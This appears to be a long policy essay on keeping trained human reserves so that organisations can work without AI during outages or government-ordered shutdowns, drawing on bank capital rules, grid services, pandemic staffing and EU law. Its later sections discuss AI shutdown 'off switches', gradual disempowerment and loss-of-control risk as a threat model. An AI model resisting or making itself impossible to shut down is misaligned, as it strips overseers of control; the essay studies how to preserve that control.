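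Electricity planners have far more data, but the DESNZ panel still warns that 34 years of past weather may not be enough to model the largest risks. NESO handles some of this uncertainty with a method called least worst regret. For each scenario, it compares the cost of each possible decision with the cost of the best decision for that scenario. The difference is the regret, and NESO looks for the decision whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

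Suppose the claims office can't tell whether to expect half a day a year without the AI or five days. With urgent cases fixed at 4,000 a day, the regrets are:

| Trained staff | Regret if 0.5 days are expected | Regret if 5 days are expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | £2.0m a year |
| 93 | £0.9m a year | £0.9m a year |
| 167 | £1.6m a year | None |

The method gives an answer of 93 people, close to the number the office already has. It can be used without probabilities, but the result depends heavily on which scenarios are included. If the worse scenario lasted ten days instead of five, the answer would be 132.

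It may be easier to start with the cost and work out how often failures would have to happen to justify it. The missing 67 people would cost £804,000 a year, which would be worthwhile if a 12-day failure happened at least once every four years. Managers can't know how often failures will happen, but they can discuss whether once in four years is plausible, given what they know about their supplier. They can also see which assumptions matter. Mobilising in one day instead of two would give 11 useful days per 12-day failure instead of 10, a gain of only 10%, while finding other work for people who would otherwise sit idle cuts the cost per person by more than three-quarters.

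### The dispute over bank capital

Banks have long argued that buffers are expensive because shareholders demand a higher return than depositors do, and that requiring them to fund more lending with equity therefore raises the cost of loans and slows the economy. Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues (2013), in *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation*, argued that this confuses a cost to shareholders with a cost to society.

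Part of their argument concerns risk. Suppose a bank has £100m of assets that earn £4m a year, and pays 3% on its debt. With £8m of equity it pays £2.76m in interest, which leaves shareholders £1.24m, a return of 15.5%. With £16m of equity it pays £2.52m in interest and the return falls to 9.25%. But a 4% fall in the value of the assets now wipes out a quarter of the equity instead of half. Shareholders carry less risk per pound, so they should accept a lower return. Multiplying the extra £8m by the old 15.5% therefore overstates the cost of the buffer.

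Other costs of equity fall on the bank but not on the country as a whole. Interest is usually tax-deductible and dividends are not, so a bank with more equity pays more tax, which goes to the public. A bank with little equity can also borrow cheaply because lenders expect the government to rescue it. Admati and colleagues concluded that much higher equity requirements would cost society very little, if anything. Admati (2024) still considered it misleading to suggest that banks had enough equity.

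The Bank of England partly disagrees. It accepts that safer banks can raise money more cheaply, but thinks this offsets only some of the extra cost of equity, so borrowers still pay some of it. It nevertheless estimates that today's requirements, compared with those before the 2008 crisis, prevent enough harm from crises to be worth about £15bn of GDP a year, or over £500 per household. It also acknowledges that capital may cost the economy less than it assumed in 2015. Its staff found 14 later studies that estimate the best level of capital, and all support a level at or above the Bank's benchmark. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about the size of the social cost, and the newer evidence somewhat strengthens Admati and colleagues' case.

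The distinction between private and social cost applies well to human reserves. If a firm pays for a reserve but bears only a quarter of the losses it prevents, the firm may reject a reserve that is worth having. For example, a reserve that is expected to be needed five days a year might save everyone together twice what it costs, but the firm would save only half the cost and call it too expensive. A firm's complaint about cost is therefore weak evidence that the reserve is too large.

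A human reserve takes people away from other work, so the claim that a bank's equity buffer is nearly free does not carry over to it. Admati and colleagues stress that a bank does not "set aside" its equity and can lend out all of it. But a claims handler who spends 24 days a year practising without the AI decides fewer claims, and someone who waits all year for a failure could have been doing another job. Liquid assets are again the closer comparison, since a bank gives up income by holding them instead of making loans. Society gives up less if the people in the reserve do useful work for the rest of the year.

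### Part-time reserves and borrowed staff

Armies keep reserves by paying people for part of the year. A US reservist traditionally trains for one weekend a month and two weeks a year, about 38 days in total, and works for another employer the rest of the time. A reservist therefore costs less in pay than a full-time soldier, who is paid all year, but reservists also need equipment and full-time staff to train them.

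The claims office could make a similar arrangement with former employees. For each person, 24 practice days would cost £6,000 and training and software £4,000, a total of £10,000 a year before any allowance for being on call. That is less than a fifth of the cost of an idle full-time employee. Getting former employees back would be difficult, however. If the office could reach and release only half of them, instead of the 80% it can reach among its own staff, each would add 15 cases a day and the break-even point would be 3.3 days. US law protects reservists' civilian jobs while they serve, but an insurer cannot require its former staff's new employers to do the same.

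Hospitals get much of their surge capacity by postponing planned operations and moving the staff to urgent patients. This costs little in a normal year, since the staff are busy with planned operations, but in an emergency the patients whose operations are postponed have to wait. Extra beds are less useful without staff. England built temporary Nightingale hospitals in 2020, and most treated few patients, partly because there were not enough trained staff. A claims office that keeps its old software but lets its staff lose their manual skills would have the same problem.

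### Paying for availability

Great Britain's Capacity Market pays power stations and other providers a fixed amount for committing to run when the system is under stress, and penalises them if they fail to deliver (Energy UK, 2026). There is one auction four years ahead and another one year ahead to adjust the total.

Auction prices vary widely. The four-year-ahead auction in March 2026 cleared at £27.10 per kilowatt a year, down from £60–£65 in the previous three auctions, according to NESO (2026). For the 40.1 GW bought, that is about £1.1bn a year. The one-year-ahead auction cleared at only £5. Existing plants can accept so little because they earn most of their income by selling electricity. The human equivalent is an allowance for staff who already have other jobs, which should cost far less than creating new posts.

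The market also discounts capacity that may be unavailable when needed. For 2030/31, the DESNZ panel recommended counting the undersea power cables to France at 71% of their full capacity. The claims office's availability and skill factor discount its fallback staff in the same way. A public body that paid firms for fallback staff should base payment on how many cases a day those staff can handle in tests, rather than on how many staff are listed.

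Black-start contracts are a better model for a small number of specialists. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start up, so after a total blackout some must be able to start without it. NESO pays certain generators to keep this ability and had 27 under contract in December 2025, typically for five years (NESO, 2025). The contracts are part of its plan to meet a legal duty, from the end of 2026, to be able to restore all of Great Britain's electricity demand within five days.

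NESO's *Annual Balancing Services Spend Report 2024 / 2025* (2025) puts the cost of the service at £37.8m for the year, a little over £1 per household. Of this, £35.7m paid for availability, although nobody needed a black start. NESO must ensure that each provider is tested at least every three years. That would be too infrequent for people whose skills fade within months, but a long contract would suit them because it would give a company time to recover the cost of training.

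NESO has sometimes contributed to the cost of equipment and feasibility studies, but this may soon change. In its *Restoration Services Voluntary Request for Information (RFI)* (2026), NESO put to the industry a design in which providers would receive a single availability fee and have to recover all their investment through it. This would make bids easier to compare but shift more of the risk to providers. For a human reserve, a separate payment for initial training might still be sensible, since a small firm could struggle to train 67 people before receiving any income from them.

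### Insurance and shared reserves

Insurance could cover some of the firm's losses during a long AI failure, but it wouldn't supply people to decide claims. It is therefore like a bank's capital, which absorbs losses, rather than its liquid assets, which meet withdrawals. It might still help indirectly if the insurer tested the reserve and charged less to firms with a high coverage ratio. If the policy also covered compensation to customers but offered no such discount, the firm would have less reason to keep trained people.

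Offices can share a reserve of staff. Suppose ten claims offices each need 167 reserve staff, which would cost each office £2.0m a year. If long failures never affect more than two offices at once, a pool of 334 would be enough for all ten, and each would pay about £400,000 a year. The staff would have to learn ten sets of rules and software, so their skill factor might be lower, but the savings could fund a good deal of extra training. However, if all ten offices use the same AI supplier and it fails, they will need 1,670 people at once, and the pool will cover 20% of the work.

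## When many organisations need their people at once

The ten offices in such a pool would know that they were sharing people, but firms can also share a reserve without knowing it, because their plans rely on the same agency, contractors or retired staff.

### Two thousand contractors on paper

Suppose ten claims offices each receive 4,000 urgent claims a day and can decide 2,400 of them with their own staff. To cover the other 1,600, each office signs a contract with the same agency for 200 contractors. A contractor who doesn't know the office's rules decides 8 claims a day, so every office reports a coverage ratio of 100%, even though the agency has promised 2,000 people in total and has only 200.

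| Offices that lose their AI together | Contractors for each | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100% |
| 2 | 100 | 80% |
| 5 | 40 | 68% |
| 10 | 20 | 64% |

If all ten offices lose their AI, the contractors raise coverage from 60% to 64%. If the contractors take two days to mobilise, each office's backlog passes 10,000 on day four, the same day as it would without them.

The agency probably wouldn't split its people evenly. One office might pay enough to get all 200, leaving it at 100% and the other nine at 60%. Higher bids can't increase the supply of claims handlers within a week. The people go to the office with the most money, whose customers may not be the ones in most trouble. Managers who foresee this will call the agency early, perhaps before they know whether they need anyone, much as depositors rush to withdraw their money when they expect others to.

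The Basel standards address a similar problem in banking. A bank may have an agreement to borrow from another bank in an emergency, but when it calculates its liquidity coverage ratio, it must assume that it can't draw any of that money, because the other bank may be short as well. A similar rule for staff would count shared contractors as zero, so each office would report 60%. That figure understates the capacity of an office that fails alone, but it is close to correct when all ten fail.

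### Travelling nurses and crashed computers

Hospitals ran into this problem during the pandemic. In spring 2020, New York appealed for nurses from other states, and many came, since most of the country still had few cases. By the following winter, hospitals almost everywhere in the US were filling up at the same time, so no quiet region had nurses to spare. By January 2022, agencies were charging about three times as much per hour for temporary nurses as they had three years earlier, according to the American Hospital Association. Some of these nurses had left permanent jobs at other hospitals for the higher pay, so hospitals were drawing their reserves partly from each other's regular staff.

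Retired staff also provided less help than one would expect from their numbers. Tens of thousands of former doctors and nurses offered to return to the UK's National Health Service in 2020, but only a small share returned to work. Many were at an age when COVID-19 was most dangerous.

The pandemic reduced the supply of staff and also raised the demand for care, whereas an AI failure need not raise demand. A closer parallel is the failure of 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the computers would not restart until a technician had worked on them individually, and thousands of organisations needed technicians on the same day. The shortage of technicians accounted for much of the delay in recovery. Six days after the failure, CrowdStrike reported that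 over 97% of the affected systems were back online. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most of its rivals recovered sooner.

### What a sector-wide test has to add up

None of the ten claims offices could find the problem in its own records, because its contract with the agency is real. Somebody has to add up all ten plans and count each person once:

Sector coverage = (capacity of firms' own staff + capacity of shared staff) / minimum service of all the firms that lose their AI

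= (24,000 + 1,600) / 40,000 = 64%

A regulator could most easily start with the agencies, asking each one how many people it has promised and how many it has, without needing names. People on two employers' lists, such as a nurse who works at two hospitals, are harder to find. The regulator would have to match the lists itself, which it could do without showing any employer another's list.

The denominator depends on which firms fail together, so the regulator needs to know who supplies each firm's AI. After the overlapping outages of 3 September, it can't assume that firms with rival suppliers will fail at different times. It also needs to track where work goes when a firm's AI fails. US hospitals disabled by ransomware sent patients to neighbouring hospitals, but ten firms that lose their AI at the same time can't all send their customers to one another.

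Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider the number of protections less informative than what they depend on. All ten offices could easily expose a shared agency by calling it in the same hour and asking how many people it could send that day.

### How the reserve shrinks without a failure

A reserve can also disappear while the AI works perfectly. The full reserve of 167 people costs the claims office about £2.0m a year, plus £250,000 for the old software. If the office decides 10,000 claims on each of 250 days, that comes to 90p a claim. A rival without a reserve can charge 90p less, and customers cannot tell the two apart until something fails.

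In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect such competitive pressure to push people out of one role after another. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in a human skill because they expect AI to take it over. This can happen before the AI is ready. If students avoid claims handling because they think it has no future, the insurer may run short of people while it still needs them.

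US hiring figures are consistent with this. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published a report on white-collar employment. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the report found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall is mostly due to employers hiring fewer people rather than dismissing workers.

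The report names AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Job postings offer a more specific clue. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the wider economy it barely changed.

New graduates seem to be having trouble too. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among graduates whose degrees most exposed them to AI. Earnings fell partly because these graduates moved to lower-paying sectors. Fortune (2026) reports that PwC analysed over a billion job postings and found that entry-level jobs in AI-exposed occupations increasingly require skills beginners lack.

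A small fall in hiring would by itself shrink the claims office's reserve only slightly. Suppose 8% of its 100 trained staff leave each year, and 8 newcomers who have learned to decide claims by hand replace them. If the office trained 5% fewer newcomers, the reserve would eventually settle at 95 people, and coverage would fall from 60% to 57%. If it stopped training them, the reserve would fall to 66 people after five years, with coverage at 40%, and to 43 people after ten, with coverage at 26%. The same would happen if the office kept hiring but gave every newcomer the AI on the first day. How newcomers learn therefore matters more to the reserve than the decline in postings so far.

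According to the report's subtitle on the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* page, AI is also opening new routes between office jobs for people who can reach them. This could help firms fill vacancies, though not necessarily their reserves.

Some years later, the shared pool shrinks too. The agency's 200 contractors learned the work at an insurer, so if insurers stop training people, the agency will have nobody to replace contractors who retire. An insurer that trains newcomers may lose them to a rival that didn't pay for training. Britain's construction industry has long had a levy on employers that funds training, whichever firm the trainee ends up working for. A similar levy could pay to train people to work without AI.

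### Being able to switch AI off

If a government ordered every firm to stop using a dangerous AI system, it would deliberately make them all need their fallback staff at once. If hospitals, banks and insurers all relied on the system, the government might be as reluctant to stop it as a firm with no fallback would be, even if it had the legal authority and physical access to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that tested procedures and people who can still do the work make stopping less disruptive.

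According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI system would be technically fairly straightforward if it ran only in data centres, and much harder once it had spread to personal computers. Most firms rent AI that runs in data centres, so for them, doing without it may be a bigger obstacle than shutting it down.

Suppose a country would lose £50bn by going without a system for a week, while leaving it running risks a loss of £500bn. If switching it off removes the danger, and nothing else matters, the break-even probability is:

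£50bn / £500bn = 10%

If human fallback cut the cost of the week to £20bn, the break-even point would be 4%. The government could then act on weaker evidence, which probably means acting sooner. Its threat to order a shutdown would also be more credible. In 2008, governments rescued large banks partly because they weren't willing to lose the services those banks provided, and regulators later made such banks plan how they could fail without a rescue. An AI developer likewise has less reason to fear a shutdown order if everyone knows the country couldn't cope with one.

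A human reserve could also encourage some of the dependence it is meant to protect against, because managers who believe they can always switch an AI system off may use it for more dangerous work. The risk is greater if nobody has tested the reserve.

Current law does little to require such a reserve. *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that the existing rules it examines on emergencies and recovery don't require organisations to be able to deliver a service without AI. The EU's AI Act provides only that robustness "may" come from measures such as backups. The paper also recommends that the supervising authority have its own plan for working without any system it might order stopped. In four of the five documented AI harms the paper examines, nothing stopped the system. Those cases show that stopping a system is often a problem, but not that a lack of trained people was the reason.

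Even with trained people in reserve, a country would still need to decide who can order a shutdown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three open questions about a national "Off Switch", including what its chain of command should be, which agencies should run it, and how far AI could spread before the switch stopped working. It says the switch would probably have several levels. Test designers should therefore state which level a test covers, because a country that could manage for a week without one company's models might need a far larger reserve to manage for a year without any advanced AI.

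### When dependence outgrows any reserve

Critics can reply that no country could afford the larger reserve. The figures for the claims office support them. The number of people it needs in reserve, relative to the number it needs for ordinary work, is:

Minimum service as a share of output × claims per person with AI / claims per person without it

= 0.4 × 120 / 24 = 2

The figure of 24 allows for the fifth of the reserve that the office can't reach. If better AI raises the rate from 120 claims a day to 600, the number of people the office needs rises from 2 times its ordinary staff to 10 times. One office might find those people in other departments. But if every employer needs extra people at once, the people in other departments are already in another employer's reserve. If each office used only its own ordinary staff, coverage could not exceed 50% at 120 claims a day, or 10% at 600.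 Any more people would have to come from jobs that don't depend on AI.

The alternative is to limit dependence. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a design rule that a deployment must never create technical or operational dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown. If such a dependency has already formed, the AI must stop its safety-relevant actions until people can safely shut it down again. The exit plans that Shelby recommends help a firm leave one provider, but they don't help when the authorities want all providers stopped.

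The claims office could follow the rule by always having people decide its 4,000 urgent claims and giving the AI only the rest. Staff who do this every day would stay in full practice and decide 40 claims each, so the office would need 100 of them, at £5.0m a year. With AI, 33 people could do the same work for about £1.7m, so this limit on AI costs £3.3m extra. If AI let each person decide 600 claims, the extra cost would be about £4.7m.

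A reserve of 167 people with other useful work is cheaper, at £2.0m. But if AI has taken over that other work, the same reserve costs £9.0m and the limit becomes a much better choice. The limit also removes the mobilisation time, since the people are already working, but customers with urgent claims never benefit from the AI, even if it is faster and more accurate than the staff.

So the critics are probably right about a long, general shutdown, and about work that AI has almost entirely taken over. They are less convincing about the loss of one supplier for a fortnight, which a country could prepare for at moderate cost. Limits on AI use also face the same competitive pressure as reserves, because an insurer that keeps its urgent claims off the AI has higher costs than one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence as a stopgap.

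### Losing influence without an outage

The main argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* raises a problem that a reserve can't solve. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to work and take part in them. As AI replaces that work, people lose some of the control they have through voting and consumer choice, and institutions have less reason to look after them. Each step may make a service faster or cheaper, and services could keep running well throughout, so it might never occur to anyone to call up the reserve.

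Some accounts of gradual decline include a shock. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Trained people could help during both the early disruptions and the final event, but they have no such opportunity when the decline involves no disruptions.

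In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that the decline would go so smoothly, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that speeds it up but leave out the feedback that would slow it down, such as resistance, political conflict and collective action. This is a fair criticism, since graduates who can't find a first job may well organise and vote. But some kinds of resistance work only while institutions need people. A strike by claims handlers does little harm to an insurer that can run without them. Jedlička gives good reasons to think that the decline isn't inevitable, but no good reason to think that opposition would come early enough to stop it.

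A falling coverage ratio would still be informative in a slow decline, because it can show a change that does not appear in ordinary performance figures. The claims office that stops training newcomers could keep deciding 10,000 claims a day for ten years while its coverage fell from 60% to 26%. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest asking whether people could reverse a delegation in practice, rather than whether they have a nominal right to. The ratio comes close to measuring this practical ability for a single service.

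The coverage ratio doesn't measure human influence, however. Hardly anyone today could run a city's telephone network with manual switchboards, and few people would call that a loss of control over society. Conversely, a ministry might have a coverage ratio of 100%, with enough people to process every benefit claim by hand, while AI writes the rules and ministers approve them unread. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures of human influence. A dependence test could add a simple one by recording how often people overrule the AI and whether their decisions stand.

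The ratio can also hide a decline in capacity if the minimum service is lowered. An office whose capacity drops from 2,400 claims a day to 1,200 can still report 60% if it lowers its minimum from 4,000 to 2,000. Anyone who follows the ratio for years should therefore also measure capacity against the original minimum, and ask why whenever an organisation lowers its minimum.

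## Using the reserve and rebuilding it

The claims office gains nothing from a full reserve of 167 people if no manager is willing to switch the AI off. Banks faced a similar choice in 2020. Regulators had spent a decade making them build capital buffers for a crisis and encouraged them to use those buffers when the pandemic came, but hardly any did.

### Banks that stayed above their buffers

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, tracked 232 banks from the end of 2019 to mid-2020 for its report *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021). Only two used their buffers at any point. One was already using its buffer before the pandemic, and the other had fully restored its buffer by the end of June.

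Most banks did not need to use their buffers. Governments supported borrowers, while regulators cut requirements and restricted dividends, so most banks kept or increased their headroom, the capital they hold above both the minimum and the buffers. But banks with less headroom lent less, and a euro-area analysis found the same after accounting for how much companies wanted to borrow. These banks may have been protecting their buffers, or they may have expected more losses.

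About a third of the supervisors in the Basel Committee's survey thought banks feared stigma. Investors might think a bank was weak if it used its buffer, so no bank wanted to go first. A fifth mentioned uncertainty about later losses or about rebuilding the buffer. A few said banks did not know how their supervisors would react, even though the authorities had said publicly that buffers were meant to be used.

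The Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) identified 26 banks that had used their buffers since 2017. Most did so because of losses or other misfortunes rather than by choice. Four ended up in resolution, the process for failing banks, and two others were sold or put up for sale. The stigma may therefore sustain itself, because if healthy banks never use their buffers, using one is a sign of trouble.

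Lowering the requirements seems to have worked better than encouragement, since the Basel Committee found that such cuts supported lending during the pandemic. If a large AI supplier failed, an insurance regulator could similarly announce that every affected insurer may run at minimum service for two weeks, so none would stand out for doing it.

### Why a manager may leave a faulty AI running

A manager who switches off the claims office's AI creates a queue within hours, and everyone knows who caused it. If the manager leaves the AI on, its wrong decisions may not come to light for months, and the supplier may get the blame. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organisations avoid assigning responsibility for failed AI because doing so exposes them to lawsuits and bad publicity. This is plausible, but Frimpong does not measure how often it happens.

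Some of the reluctance is reasonable. Suppose a wrong decision costs £1,000, an undecided urgent claim costs £200, and staff working by hand get 3% of claims wrong. Once they have mobilised, the office's present 100 staff can decide 2,400 of the 4,000 urgent claims each day:

Mistakes: 2,400 × 3% × £1,000 = £72,000

Undecided claims: 1,600 × £200 = £320,000

Total: £392,000

The AI would decide all 4,000, so its mistakes would cost as much only if it got 9.8% of them wrong:

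£392,000 / (4,000 × £1,000) = 9.8%

Leaving the AI on is better when its error rate is below the break-even rate. With 167 people, every urgent claim gets decided, and the break-even rate falls to 3%, which is the staff's own error rate.

### Rules for switching over and back

The office should agree on its rules before a failure, when nobody is under pressure to explain a backlog. The rules below are based on judgement, because no study has compared different sets.

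The manager on duty should be able to switch the AI off without asking anyone. If the error rate passes the break-even point, or an outage lasts until the latest time when staff can be called in, the office should switch to manual work unless a named director gives a signed reason for waiting. Frimpong's checklist for withdrawing an AI system also sets triggers in advance, but it requires a signature to authorise the withdrawal. Requiring a signature to keep the AI running seems better, because somebody then has to defend the decision to leave a suspect system on.

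The 6,000 less urgent claims a day are the first work to drop, followed by internal reports, projects and courses. If that is not enough, the office could pay very small claims without investigating them and accept some extra fraud. It should keep rechecking a sample of decisions, however busy it gets, or it will not notice when tired staff start making more mistakes.

Air traffic control is a useful guide for setting shifts. UK controllers normally work for at most two hours before a half-hour break, and for no more than ten hours in a shift. General UK working-time law is looser. It caps the average working week at 48 hours, usually measured over 17 weeks, so it would allow a fortnight of very long hours. The office could use its drills to find out when errors pass 3% and end shifts before then. In a long failure, it might also give each person one day in five away from manual claims. That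 would cut coverage from 60% to 48%, and raise the number of people needed for full coverage from 167 to 209.

Once the AI is back, the order of work matters a great deal. After ten days without it, the office has 20,800 urgent claims and 60,000 others waiting. Suppose overtime lets it decide 12,000 a day, against 10,000 new ones. Clearing everything takes 80,800 / 2,000, or about 40 working days. But if the office takes urgent claims first, it can clear the urgent backlog in under three:

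20,800 / (12,000 − 4,000) = 2.6 days

Before the AI returns, the office should know why it failed and should test it on current claims. While staff work by hand, the AI can decide the same claims without anyone acting on its answers. If it normally gets 2% wrong, the office might set the pass mark at no more than 12 mistakes in 500 claims. An AI whose error rate had doubled to 4% would pass less than 5% of the time, while one still at 2% would pass about four times in five. A sound AI that failed could be retested, although each retest also gives a faulty AI another chance to pass.

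Five hundred claims are only about a fifth of a day's manual work. But an independent expert has to settle the disagreements, because staff make mistakes too. The AI could then take back the less urgent claims first, while the reserve stays in place for a few days in case the AI fails again.

### A floor and a part that can run down

Basel rules require banks to keep CET1 capital above a hard minimum of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. They add a buffer of 2.5%, which a bank may draw on in bad times if it accepts limits on dividends and bonuses. Banks seem to treat the minimum and the buffer much the same. The Basel Committee cites a study of 70 euro-area banks whose capital targets responded no more strongly to the minimum than to the buffers.

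If a regulator required 100% coverage every day, the claims office would break the rule whenever it used its reserve, because many of its people would need leave afterwards. A regulator could instead set a target of 100% and a floor of 60%. Between those levels, the office could operate as usual but could not cut trained staff or hand more work to AI, and it would have perhaps six months to get back to 100%. Below 60%, it would have to return some urgent claims to people permanently or take on less business.

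These penalties could start small and increase as coverage falls. Eight of the 13 jurisdictions that the Basel Committee surveyed limit bank payouts in this way, while five ban payouts as soon as a bank enters its buffer. A gradual scale should make managers less afraid to start using the reserve, but the Committee found no significant evidence that markets reacted differently under the two approaches.

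A second requirement can also make a buffer unusable. About 10% of the 144 banks in another Basel Committee sample could not have used any of their buffer without breaching the leverage ratio, a separate limit on borrowing. The claims office would have the same problem if people in its reserve were also required to oversee another AI system. To call them up, it would have to leave that system unsupervised or switch it off as well.

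### An accounting team that lost its software

A reserve that an organisation has neglected for years is much harder to rebuild than one it has just used. For over a decade, a Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees relied on a specialised program to calculate how fixed assets, such as machinery, lose value for accounting and tax purposes. In 2015, managers decided to replace it with a general accounting system that left most of this work to people with spreadsheets. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) interviewed the accountants about the effects in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*.

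The accountants had struggled to say which features the new system needed, because they did not know everything the old one did. The company left out one function that it considered a luxury. That function allocated the differences between two sets of depreciation figures, and for two years nobody did this by hand. The accountants discovered the problem only when the balance sheet did not add up.

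One of them had known the work before the program arrived but had lost the skill, and another had never learned it. They recovered by studying the regulations, copying the old program's tax forms into spreadsheets and checking their results against past records. They also wrote manuals, took courses and paid the program's maker for advice. A firm that loses its AI supplier may have nobody to ask, and copying a form won't show it how a model makes decisions.

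Only three of the people interviewed had used both systems, and nobody had tested their skills beforehand. The case is good evidence that lost skill can stay hidden, but not of how often this happens. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, a follow-up by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), concluded that both workers and managers can fail to notice the loss.

Frimpong calls this kind of loss "capability debris", meaning the judgement and expertise that an organisation still lacks after it has removed an AI system. An evaluator detects it by asking whether staff could competently do the pre-AI task today and by looking at evidence such as error rates in manual work. This is close to a dependence test, but Frimpong's checklist applies it after the system has gone, which is too late to check a reserve.

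The paper also describes "procedural debris", where the steps of a job still assume that the AI's output exists. A claims handler might know how to decide a claim but be unable to close the file without entering a risk score. Capability debris is a useful concept, but Frimpong adds little evidence for it. Neither of the paper's main cases, Amazon's abandoned hiring tool and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, documents staff who had lost a skill. Frimpong cites the Finnish study as evidence of skill loss.

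### How long retraining takes

A bank rebuilds its capital mainly by keeping its profits. If the small bank that lost £2m earns £1m a year and pays no dividends, it recovers in two years. According to the Basel Committee, the rating agency Fitch typically expects banks to refill their buffers within two years, and its competitor Moody's within two to three. A bank that needs capital sooner can also sell new shares.

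The time needed to rebuild a reserve of people depends on the job. A US bank teller needs about a month of on-the-job training. A UK nurse needs a three-year degree, but one whose registration has lapsed can usually return after a course of three to twelve months. A UK radiologist finishes medical school, works for two years as a junior doctor, and then trains for another five years. A hospital that let its radiologists go would therefore depend for years on hiring them from other hospitals.

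Training also takes teachers. Suppose a claims handler needs three months to reach the full manual rate, and an experienced colleague can teach four people at a time. With ten teachers, the office can train the 67 people it lacks in two rounds, or six months. With only two teachers, it needs nine rounds, or more than two years, unless some of the first trainees become teachers themselves. The office should therefore start rebuilding while it still has enough people who can teach.

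Trainees need real cases as well. If 67 trainees each decide 500 claims, they need 33,500 in total, or a little over three days of the office's normal volume. Common claims are easy to find, but a trainee could wait years to see an unusual fraud, so the office should archive rare claims.

After a two-week failure, by contrast, the staff have had plenty of practice and mostly need rest, which the office could give them in turns.

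### What the law already requires

Existing law requires many organisations to oversee their AI, but much less often requires them to be able to work without it. The UK's operational resilience rules for financial firms come closest to such a requirement. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to keep their important services within their impact tolerances during severe but plausible disruptions. They must also identify the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service needs, and test whether they can stay within tolerance.

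After the overlapping outages of 3 September, the loss of a major AI supplier is surely a plausible disruption. But the UK rules require a result and let each firm choose its method, so a firm could rely on a second model and keep no human reserve. The rules don't set hours of practice or a skill factor. If a firm's plan relies on manual work, a supervisor could reasonably ask for the coverage ratio and the date of the last test.

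The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep critical or important functions running when their technology fails. Senior management must approve and oversee the plans for doing this, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*, and The Art of Service's *DORA-Art.11* adds that firms must test them at least once a year. A technical standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), includes a provision, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 26*, that recovery plans must state what triggers their activation and deactivation. An EU bank therefore already needs rules for switching over and back.

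The standard covers staffing only by requiring plans to consider what happens if too many key staff are unavailable. That requirement concerns the loss of staff, not their use as a replacement for the firm's technology. None of these provisions specifies how well or how often staff must practise doing a system's work by hand.

The EU's AI Act is mostly about oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI so that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use it, and stop it in a safe state. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act can therefore force a lender to stop using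 its credit-scoring AI, but these articles don't require the lender to have anyone who could do the scoring instead.

The Act's optional backup plans do not fill this gap. The European Commission's *Article 15* presents them as a form of technical redundancy, and DATUREX's *Recital 75* describes fail-safe plans as ways for a system to interrupt its own operation safely. The Act's separate duty on AI literacy is weaker still. Since the July 2026 amendments, firms must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

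Even the high-risk duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Once they apply, a lender could meet its duty to oversee the AI by employing two well-trained people who can spot a bad credit score and know when to stop the system. But if those two could assess only 40 applications a day between them and the minimum service were 400, the lender's coverage ratio would be 10%.
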